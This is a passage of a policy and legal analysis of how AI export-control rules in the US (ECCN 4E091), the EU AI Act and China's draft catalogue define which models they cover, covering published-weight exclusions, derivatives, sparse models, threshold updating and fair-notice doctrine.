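Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compress it, train it further or combine it with another. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, held more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. A scope clause that ignored derivatives would let a developer escape it with a small change to the weights, while one that covered them all would apply to thousands of hobbyists. The US rule of January 2025 and China's draft both deal with this problem partly through exclusions for published models, and these exclusions change which models their thresholds cover.

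### Published weights in ECCN 4E091

A note to the US entry excludes published weights, however much compute was used to train the model. US export law generally treats material as published once the public can get it without restrictions on redistributing it. If a developer allows downloads but forbids redistribution, the weights might therefore not count as published.

Because of the exclusion, a US company could lawfully have posted a covered model's weights online for anyone, including a customer in Brazil. To send the weights only to that customer, it would have needed a licence, and officials would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

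The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for the exclusion. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers kept their improved methods secret. It also thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now", citing independent researchers who study the safety of open models and small companies that build translation software on them. The first two reasons described the market in January 2025 and could stop being true.

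### A threshold that rises with open models

A second exclusion applies to some closed models. Officials identify the most advanced published model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks, and estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. The entry does not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than this estimate.

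A closed model trained from scratch with C operations is therefore covered only if:

C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ R

In January 2025 R was probably below 10^26, so the second condition made no difference. If a developer then published the most capable open model so far, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations using the best published methods, R would rise to 2 × 10^26. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which needed a licence the day before, would no longer need one, even though neither the model nor the regulation had changed. A Chinese developer could therefore loosen a US export control by publishing such an open model.

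The bureau saw little harm in this because someone planning an attack could download the open model and would have no reason to steal a weaker closed one.

R can be lower or higher than the compute that the open model used. If its developer used 2 × 10^26 operations inefficiently and the best published methods need only 1.2 × 10^26, then R is 1.2 × 10^26 and the closed model at 1.5 × 10^26 still needs a licence. If a developer with secret methods publishes the weights of a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations but would take everyone else 2 × 10^26, then R is 2 × 10^26.

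To give exporters certainty, the note adds that R "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". This protects a company from suddenly needing a licence for a model it has been exporting freely, but it also means that the exclusion covers more capable models every year. Suppose R is 2 × 10^26, methods improve threefold a year for two years, and no better open model appears. The entry would still exclude a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations by the new methods, even though it would be as good as one trained with 1.35 × 10^27 by the old methods, nearly seven times R.

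In its explanation of the rule, the bureau described the exclusion more simply, as one for closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. The note compares training operations instead, which can give a different result. It excludes the efficient model in the last example, even though that model is more powerful than the open one. A badly trained closed model that used 3 × 10^26 operations might be less powerful than the open one, but the rule would still cover it.

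### Closed models built on open ones

A company can also take an open model, train it further and keep the result to itself. The entry leaves out such a model unless the additional training exceeds the higher of two figures:

2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25 percent of R

The second figure is a share of R, regardless of the compute of the model the company started from. A closed derivative that exceeds the limit needs a licence only if its total compute also reaches both 10^26 and R.

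In the first case, R is 8 × 10^25. A quarter of that is 2 × 10^25, which is below the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10^25, so the fixed figure is the limit. A company takes an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and trains it with 3 × 10^25 more. The added training exceeds the limit, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds both 10^26 and R, so the company needs a licence to export the weights.

In the second case, a better open model has raised R to 2 × 10^26, so the limit is 5 × 10^25. A company that starts from this model and adds the same 3 × 10^25 operations needs no licence, even though its model took more than twice as much total compute as the one in the first case. It would need a licence if it added 6 × 10^25 operations.

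The entry sets the fixed figure at 2.5 × 10^25 operations, but the bureau's explanation gives it as 2 × 10^25. A company that added 2.2 × 10^25 operations would be under the limit in the entry but over the one in the explanation. The entry prevails, but a cautious company might have asked the bureau first.

This allowance applies only to models derived from published models. The bureau wanted to let people fine-tune open models for useful purposes without a licence. A company that fine-tunes a covered closed model still has a covered model, however little training it adds.

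### The European one-third guideline

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, so regulators have to know whether a company that modifies another's model has become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says that this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

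The fraction is a rule of thumb. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. A company that neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original took should use a limit of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. This fallback can be much stricter than the true limit. If the original took 9 × 10^25 operations, the true limit is 3 × 10^25, but a company that cannot estimate that figure has to apply a limit nine times lower.

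The table compares the two rules for a company that adds training to an open model and keeps the result closed. All figures are in operations.

| Open model | R | Added training | Total | Covered by 4E091? | New provider in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^26 | No | No |
| 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 | No | No |
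| 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | No | Yes |

In the last row, the company has doubled the compute of an older open model. The result is clearly a new model under the European guideline. The US entry does not cover it because its total compute is still below R, which means the best open model is probably at least as good.

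The EU limit and the one in 4E091 also have different consequences. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that becomes a provider in the EU by modifying a model has duties only for its modification, unless the original posed systemic risk, in which case it takes on all the duties for such models. If the modification stays below the limit, the original developer remains responsible for the original model. Under 4E091, a company could export a closed derivative below the limit to any destination without a licence, so a mistake in setting the limit matters more in an export rule.

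The Commission treats a developer's own changes differently from an outsider's. A model remains the same model however its developer changes it after the large pre-training run starts, including by fine-tuning after release. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), under an earlier version of the guidelines, a developer's own modification could have created a new model. An export rule could adopt the definition in the final guidelines. If the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 had used it, Claude Fable 5.1 would have counted as Fable 5, provided Anthropic built both on the same pre-training run.

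### Quantised, merged and distilled models

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. Because it needs little or no training, a quantised copy of an open model stays outside 4E091, and an outsider who makes one in the EU does not become a provider. A quantised copy of a covered closed model should remain covered. An exporter could object that the entry defines parameters as values "learned during training" and that rounded values do not fit that definition. The bureau seems to have anticipated this objection, at least for models trained abroad, because it named quantisation among the techniques that leave a model within the entry.

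Merging is harder to handle under both rules. The simplest method is to average the weights of two models with the same architecture, which takes almost no computation. Suppose a company merges two closed models that each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. If it trained them separately, the merged model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total and is arguably covered, although neither parent was. If the two share 5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training, the total is only 7 × 10^25 distinct operations. The bureau tells developers in its notes not to count any operation twice, but the instruction appears in a passage about synthetic data.

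A company might also average a small proportion of an open model's weights into a covered closed model and claim that the result derives from published weights with no additional training. Officials would presumably answer that the closed model's training counts as additional training, but the company would have an argument because the note does not mention merging models.

Merging two models made by others uses far less compute than the EU's threshold of a third of the original compute, even if the merged model is much more capable than either parent. Regulators could still apply the underlying test of whether the change is significant. The Commission lists merging, quantisation and distillation among the reasons it is difficult to say where one model ends and another begins.

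Distillation usually produces new weights. Under 4E091, a teacher model's training compute counts toward the student's total only if the teacher's weights are unpublished, so a company can distil the best open model and keep the student closed without counting the teacher's compute.

The European guideline is less clear about whether a student model trained by an outside company is a modified version of the teacher or a new model. Suppose training the teacher took 6 × 10^25 operations and training the student took 5 × 10^24. If the student is a modified version, the added training is a twelfth of the original, which is too little to make the company a provider. If it is a new model, the company has the basic duties of any provider.

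### Chains of small changes

Several companies can also modify a model one after another. Suppose R is 8 × 10^25 and company A adds 2 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 8 × 10^25. A keeps the result closed and passes it to company B, which adds another 2 × 10^25. Each company stays within the limit of 2.5 × 10^25, but together they have added 4 × 10^25 operations to the published model, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^26. The note appears to count all the training since publication, so B's model is covered.

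If A had published its version, B could have restarted its count of operations from there. This would be only a limited loophole, because A would have to give its model to everyone else too, and B would be ahead of the public by only the last 2 × 10^25 operations.

The European guideline compares the compute used in each modification with that of the original model. Read literally, this means that if two companies in turn each add a quarter of the original compute, neither becomes the provider of the final model, even though together they have added half. Regulators could still count the steps together if they judged that the capabilities had changed significantly, but the compute fraction alone doesn't require this.

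### Published and newly released models in China's draft

The Chinese ministries distinguish between models that are already public and models that a company is about to release. According to the commerce ministry's explanation, reproduced in full by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026), technology that is already public through open-sourcing or academic papers would fall outside the controls. A company that wanted to open-source a restricted technology would get an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as essentially "report and export".

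The Straits Times names Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as a model above the draft's size limit. Its weights are already public, so the draft would not restrict them. Once the catalogue took effect, Moonshot would need a licence to release an equally large successor, even if the ministry quickly granted every application.

A company can put a model's weights online under either an exclusion or an automatic licence. It has no duties for an excluded model, but to get an automatic licence it has to tell the government what it is about to publish. The government can later slow the licensing procedure, add conditions or stop granting licences without redrafting the scope clause. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asks whether the scheme will be little more than paperwork or a new way to control Chinese open-source AI. In ChinaTalk's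 view, the registration duty already in force is meant to give Beijing better data for deciding what to license.

An automatic licence also applies only to restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. Prohibited technologies include models trained on the most sensitive category of Chinese data. The developer of such a model could not open-source it by reporting the release unless the model was already public.

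Publishing the weights would not exempt the other items the draft covers, which include important checkpoints, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out. A company that had published only the final weights would still need a licence to send a foreign partner the unpublished training code.

The ministry's explanation sets no threshold, like the American 25 percent or the European third, for how far a company can retrain a public model before the result becomes a new one. It does exempt "lightweight" deployment on local devices from the controls, which might free a quantised or distilled version that runs on a phone. Without a definition of "lightweight", it is hard to know how large such a model could be.

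The registration duty is already in force, but none of these reliefs is yet. A company that publishes weights under an open licence arguably licenses them for use abroad, which is one of the acts it must now register.

### Whether the exclusions defeat the purpose

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, argues that 4E091 covered only a narrow class of models because it left out open weights. That was a fair description of the entry's reach, and the criticism has grown stronger since. An article in Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. A licence requirement for closed US models does little to restrict a foreign buyer who can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good.

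Whether this leaves the control with nothing to protect depends on how far closed models are ahead of open ones. While closed models are clearly ahead, a rule that keeps their weights from being stolen or sold protects capabilities that nobody can get by downloading an open model. Few companies would publish a model worth billions of dollars just to avoid applying for a licence. Once open models catch up, the control has less to protect, and R automatically removes the weaker closed models from the entry.

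Supporters of the exclusion reply that controlling published weights would be futile. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter in favour of open models, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous and would damage American innovation and influence. It proposes assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release.

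If publication cannot be undone, that is a good reason to exclude weights that are already online. It is a much weaker reason to exclude future releases, because until a company publishes a model, the government has one identifiable party to stop. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. There is also more reason to examine a dangerous model before release if it cannot be recalled afterward. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* goes further and calls for a ban on models that fail a mandatory safety review, including open ones.

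China's draft would give its government that opportunity to intervene, although a licence blocks no transfers as long as it is granted automatically. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft signalled a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models. CNAS had earlier noted a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their best models, including a possible bar on public release. Given that history, a developer may reasonably doubt that the licences will stay automatic.

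Even if officials refused almost nobody, a check before release would require small developers to work out whether their models were covered, and researchers would have to wait for models they now get at once. The check would also apply only to developers within the government's jurisdiction. The Chinese government could have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, but a US licence requirement for open releases would have left the model online and restricted only its American competitors.

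## Combining several tests and updating them

A scope clause with only one test will miss some models its drafters wanted to cover. Drafters can add tests, but the effect depends on whether a model has to meet all of them or just one. China's Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, the draft revision of its export catalogue, is the clearest example.

### Three alternative tests

One entry in the draft would require a licence to export the core technology of certain large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, a model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three conditions:

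- its training took at least 10^26 operations,
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

No released Chinese model met the first condition on 20 October 2026. According to ChinaTalk, four met the second: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, according to People's Daily Overseas Edition's *如何炼成全球参数最大开源模型* (2026). The draft excludes technology that is already public, so the parameter test would restrict the weights of at most three existing models.

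It will probably affect many more future models. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above one trillion parameters, and their next releases could well pass two trillion, according to ChinaTalk. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, The Straits Times reported.

The models that meet the third condition are much harder to count. ChinaTalk quotes a note in the draft that refers to public evaluations by mainstream Chinese or foreign testing organisations and by large industrial platforms. These may rank models by overall performance, specialised abilities, number of calls worldwide, safety, training efficiency or other measures. The note names no ranking body, and a top-ten place on a single measure could be enough. If three organisations each ranked models on five measures, there would be 15 top-ten lists with 150 places in total.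 The same models would fill many of those places and foreign models would take others, but the test could still cover far more than ten Chinese models.

A test based on the number of calls could cover fairly weak models, because developers often choose a cheap, fast model for routine work. In the last full week of November 2026, four of the five most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*. Usage of the Chinese models on the list had risen 49 percent in a week, so such rankings can change quickly.

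Specialised rankings also bring more models under the test. China Review News' *中國大模型正躋身全球第一梯隊* (2025) reported that a Baidu model ranked second for text on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and that Z.ai's GLM-4.6 was among the leaders in programming. Both could have met the third condition in December 2025, but they may since have dropped out of the top ten. A model's rank counts at the time of export, so a company could sign a contract while its model was in eleventh place and need a licence by the delivery date.

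### Why compute and parameters diverge

Most of the difference between the first two counts comes from mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models. (A dense model uses all its parameters for every token.) Training compute depends on the parameters in use, whereas the Chinese size test counts the total. If N is the total number of parameters, s the share in use and D the number of training tokens, then:

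C ≈ 6sND

For a model with 2 trillion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, this gives s × 4.8 × 10^26 operations. A dense model of that size would need almost five times the threshold of 10^26, but a sparse one would stay below the threshold if it used less than about 21 percent of its parameters per token.

Recent Chinese models use far less than that. Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026) gives the figures for iFlytek's Spark-X2.6, and unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) gives those for a model from China Telecom. The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B appears to follow the usual convention, which would mean 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones. To make the models comparable, the last column of the table assumes 40 trillion training tokens for each, so it does not estimate what the developers actually used.

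| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share | Operations for 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark-X2.6 | 293 billion | 30 billion | 10% | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Xing4.1-Preview | 285 billion | 17 billion | 6% | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4% | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| A dense model of the same size as Qwen | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 100% | 5.8 × 10^26 |

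The dense model in the last row would reach 10^26 operations after about 7 trillion tokens. The Qwen model would need about 175 trillion.

ChinaTalk points out that developers with few chips often choose sparse designs, and that training compute understates how strong their models are. It therefore considers total parameters a much better proxy for China's most advanced models. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, and one could stop at 1.9 trillion, probably without losing much performance.

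A compute test can also cover models that the size test misses. A dense model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, but it would have only a quarter of the parameters needed to meet the size test. A developer would have to limit both size and compute to avoid these two tests, and the ranking test would still cover its model if it was among the best in the world.

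When meeting any one of several tests is enough for a model to be covered, the tests' mistakes add up. If three tests each wrongly covered 10 percent of harmless models, and their mistakes were independent, together they would wrongly cover 27 percent. The real figure would probably be lower, because large models also tend to use a lot of compute and rank highly, so the tests would often wrongly cover the same models.

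### "And" or "or"

A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times described the draft differently, as a restriction on the core technology of models trained on "important data" and containing at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking among the world's top ten. China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

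Akin treats training on important data as a separate ground for control. Jincheng Tongda & Neal also list it separately and read compute, size and rank as alternatives. The table shows how much difference this makes for five invented models. The news report did not mention the compute test and left unclear whether a top-ten model must also use important data.

| Invented model | Lawyers' reading | News report's wording |
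|---|---|---|
| 2.4 trillion parameters, no important data, unranked | Restricted | Not restricted |
| 2.4 trillion parameters, 5% important data, unranked | Restricted | Restricted |
| 100 billion parameters, 5% important data, unranked | Restricted | Not restricted |
| 500 billion parameters, no important data, fifth in usage | Restricted | Unclear |
| 500 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10^26 operations, no important data, unranked | Restricted | Not restricted |

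The Bloomberg report gave Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as examples of models above 2 trillion parameters. Their size alone brings them under the restriction if "or" is correct. If "and" were correct, outsiders would also need to know whether Moonshot and Alibaba had trained them on important data, and companies rarely publish that much about their training data.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exclusions from the entry on important data. One exempts models whose training data contained no more than 0.1 percent important data, if the developer meets several conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing that data. The other exempts important data that the public can lawfully obtain. Neither exclusion applies to the entry on core technology, so a company with a 2.4-trillion-parameter model would need a licence even if important data made up only 0.05 percent of the model's training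 data.

### The registration duty and the draft

The licence requirement was only a proposal, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October. The commerce ministry's explanation, which IT之家 reprinted, lists the acts that trigger this duty: transferring ownership abroad, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and a change that puts the technology's owner under foreign control. The ministry can add other acts. Companies also have to register exports they had begun but not finished by that date.

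ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a temporary registration requirement. ChinaTalk also connects the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed.

The three tests already matter, even though no licence depends on them yet, because companies have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. For example, a developer that wants to license its weights to a customer in Brazil has to work out whether its model is in the top ten of some ranking. Akin warns that it is still unsettled which technologies and activities are covered.

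The comment period ended on 15 November. That month, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* called the plan a draft proposal. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, says the final scope would follow the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, also describes a proposed amendment. Neither law firm mentions a final catalogue, but both seem to have written while the consultation was still open, so their texts are weak evidence of the plan's status in December.

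The ministries proposed the previous revision in January 2025 and adopted it about six months later, on 15 July. At the same pace, the AI entries would take effect around the end of April 2027. That estimate is weak because it rests on one precedent and the AI entries are considerably more complicated.

Some developers have already changed their products. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are less capable of cyberattacks, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The draft has separate entries for AI tools that write malicious code or find software flaws, which could explain why the models are less capable of cyberattacks. But the Chinese government had also sent other signals about AI risks, and a company can have commercial reasons to keep its weights private.

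### Presumptions and joint conditions

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it meets the threshold of 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

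The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its number of parameters, benchmark results and number of users. The EU can therefore correct errors in both directions, whereas 4E091 had no such second stage. The largest Chinese models, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, are above the EU's threshold but well below the one in China's own draft.

An export rule could work the same way, requiring a licence for every model above a threshold unless the developer persuaded officials that its model was harmless. The weights would stay in the country during the review, so a mistake would delay the developer but would not release a dangerous model. The government would need enough experts to review the arguments quickly and would have to say what evidence it accepts, since a developer cannot test for every possible danger.

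California's SB 53, an AI transparency law signed in September 2025, instead applies its heavier duties only to companies that meet two conditions. A "large frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that meets only the compute condition has lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents.

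Joint conditions make a rule narrower. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that rents enough chips for a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations does not have to publish the plan, and neither does a large retailer that trains only small models. Joint conditions make sense for a duty that takes staff and money to fulfil, but they would be a poor choice for a restriction on transfers, because a model's weights are equally dangerous whether the seller is rich or poor. They are also easier to avoid, since a company only has to fail one of them.

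*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out principles that help explain the difference. Newsom had requested the report, which took no position on any bill, and it came out three months before he signed SB 53. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that policymakers state what they want to achieve before they choose a measure, such as training compute or the number of users. Bommasani and colleagues also want policymakers to be able to change a threshold's value and to replace a measure that no longer works.

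### Keeping the number fixed

The simplest way to handle technical change is to keep the threshold fixed. Companies always know the number, and nobody has to review it. But as developers spend more on training, a fixed compute threshold covers more models, and as compute requirements fall, some models stay below it despite being as capable as those it covers.

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast the first effect in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 (90 percent confidence intervals). They also expected the number of new models above these thresholds to rise each year.

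By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations. From there, developers would need to release about 20 more a year to reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range and about 80 a year to reach the top. The lower rate looks easily achievable.

The forecast for 10^26 operations is harder to check because the leading US developers do not publish their training compute. The true number of models may end up towards the bottom of the range, since Chinese developers had released no model above that threshold by October 2026 and OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But developers are putting more compute into reinforcement learning, which could push many models over the threshold if regulators count it.

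### Revision by officials

A government can also let officials change the threshold as technology improves. The United States did this with computers in the 1990s. It measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence to export machines above certain speeds. In early 1994, it raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. From 1996, it set separate limits for different groups of countries. The table shows the limits for a group that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

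| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in just over six years. Without these increases, exporters would soon have needed licences for ordinary business machines. But the government left the limit unchanged for almost four years, then raised it five times in two and a half years. For much of the period, it was therefore reacting to products that were already on the market or soon would be.

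Congress slowed the process as well. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. The president could raise that level, but the change took effect only 180 days after he reported it to Congress. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. The wait gave legislators time to object to a careless change, but computers kept getting faster in the meantime.

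Raising the limit was not enough in the long run, because a buyer could get much of the performance of a supercomputer by linking many ordinary computers that were each below it. In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with another measure of performance. Bommasani and colleagues recommend allowing for this kind of change. Training compute may need replacing too if developers keep finding other ways to improve their models.

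China already revises its catalogue in this way. In July 2025, its ministries published changes that took effect the same day. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, reports that the ministries removed technologies for traditional Chinese buildings and added methods for making battery cathodes. For the AI entries, the commerce ministry promises "dynamic adjustment", in which officials remove technologies that are no longer advanced, but it has not committed to a schedule.

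The EU and California have more formal procedures. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states can block. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Officials can therefore update the Chinese thresholds much faster than the Californian ones, and can also tighten them with little warning.

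### Thresholds that follow the frontier

Drafters can define a threshold relative to the best or largest models at the time, instead of asking officials to revise a number. The top-ten test in China's draft does this, as did the exclusion in 4E091 for closed models that needed no more compute than the best open one.

Kumar and Manning examined a threshold at one tenth of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models would exceed it each year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator with a fixed budget could plan for that number much more easily than for one that grows every year.

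The disadvantage is that one company can move the threshold for everyone. Suppose the largest training run took 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. A rival's model trained with 10^26 operations needs a licence. If the leading company then trains a model with 3 × 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26 and the rival can export the same model without one. The regulator could limit this effect by using the fifth-largest run instead, but it would need reliable figures for at least five training runs, some of them abroad.

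A country that is behind also has to decide whether to base its threshold on the world's largest training runs or its own. With a threshold of 5 × 10^25, no Chinese model released by October 2026 would have needed a licence. If Chinese officials had used the largest domestic run instead, the threshold would have been about 2 × 10^24 and would have covered many models that are ordinary by world standards. China's draft combines a changing global ranking with two fixed thresholds, so a large model remains restricted even after it drops out of the top ten.

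### Expiry dates

Drafters can also make a restriction end on a set date unless the government renews it. Officials must then decide at regular intervals whether they still want the rule, though the threshold can become outdated between renewals. The Chinese registration duty instead ends when the revised catalogue takes effect. No date is set for that, so the duty could last indefinitely if the ministries never finish the revision.

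Mayer Brown suggested the temporary US category 0Y521 for frontier models. An entry in this category lasts one year unless the Bureau of Industry and Security extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. In January 2020 the bureau used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images and other geographical data. It extended that entry in January 2021 and January 2022.

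A company that expects a restriction to lapse in two months may also delay a sale until then. The company gains nothing by waiting if officials renew the restriction at the last moment, but if they forget to, it could legally export a dangerous model.

The government may also use other powers to keep a restriction in force after it expires. Congress let the Export Administration Act, then the main US law on exports of civilian goods with military uses, lapse in 2001. Presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers for 17 years, until Congress passed a replacement.

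## Whether a developer can tell in advance if a model is covered

A threshold that moves with the frontier may stay relevant longer than a fixed one, but a company that wants to send a model file abroad has to know whether it needs a licence now. Four questions determine how clear a scope clause is to that company.

- **Can anyone know the answer?** The clause has to define the fact that decides whether a model is covered. "At least 2 trillion parameters" does this and "powerful models" does not.
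- **Can the exporter know it before acting?** A company chooses the number of parameters before it trains a model, but it can't test the model for dangerous abilities until the model exists.
- **Does the exporter hold the facts?** A developer knows its own training compute. A customer who bought the weights usually doesn't.
- **Will the answer stay the same?** A model's place in a ranking can change overnight, even if nobody touches the model.

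A clause can be precise and still leave developers unable to tell in advance whether a model is covered. The threshold in the US testing framework of June 2026 may be perfectly precise, but it is classified, so developers can't see it or apply it to their models.

### Fair notice in US law

US courts mainly consider whether a law defines the fact that decides a case. The constitutional guarantee of due process bars them from enforcing a law so vague that people have to guess what it forbids. In *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required contractors on state projects to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality" or risk fines and prison. It did so because employers in the same area paid different rates and nobody could say how far a locality extended.

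ECCN 4E091 had a similar weakness. It excluded closed models that were less capable than the best open model, as measured by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", but it didn't specify which benchmarks to use or how to combine them.

In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court explained that vague laws trap people who had no fair warning, let officials enforce them arbitrarily, and make people avoid lawful conduct that seems too close to the boundary.

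In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a law is vague when it is unclear what fact must be proved, not merely when that fact is hard to prove. A threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore probably survive a vagueness challenge, even from a company that had no way to find out how much compute went into a model it bought.

Courts are also more lenient towards rules for businesses. *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) concerned a town that required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs. The Court upheld the requirement, reasoning that businesses can read the rules in advance and ask officials what they mean. It added that courts should be stricter when a law carries criminal penalties, and stricter still when it threatens free speech. It also said that a requirement of intent can make up for some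 vagueness.

US export law has both criminal and civil penalties. To get a conviction, prosecutors have to show that an exporter broke the law willfully, which generally means it knew its conduct was unlawful. A company that honestly counted 9.5 × 10^25 operations when the correct figure was 1.05 × 10^26 is therefore unlikely to be convicted. But the Bureau of Industry and Security can impose a civil fine without proving intent.

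Two appeals court cases on exports involved official decisions that the exporters could not have looked up beforehand. In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), the government prosecuted a man for trying to send riflescopes to Indonesia without a licence. Officials had decided that the scopes were military equipment but had never published the decision. The court reversed his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew about the licence requirement, and it sharply criticised their reliance on the unpublished decision. In *United States v. Zhen Zhou Wu* (2013), the court held that the US list of military exports was clear enough for criminal cases. But it threw out two convictions because the trial judge had told the jury to accept a State Department decision, made after the exports, that the exported parts were on the list.

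An is-informed letter avoids this problem only for the company that receives it. Anthropic could not have claimed ignorance after it received the letter of June 2026.

A vagueness challenge to a numerical threshold is unlikely to succeed. Cremean argues that courts will uphold agencies' decisions on exports. A ranking test that didn't say which ranking to use, or a rule on "dangerous" models that didn't define the term, would be easier to challenge. A Chinese exporter has the same practical difficulty in working out what "top ten" means in China's draft, although the US Constitution doesn't apply to it.

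### Self-classification and official answers

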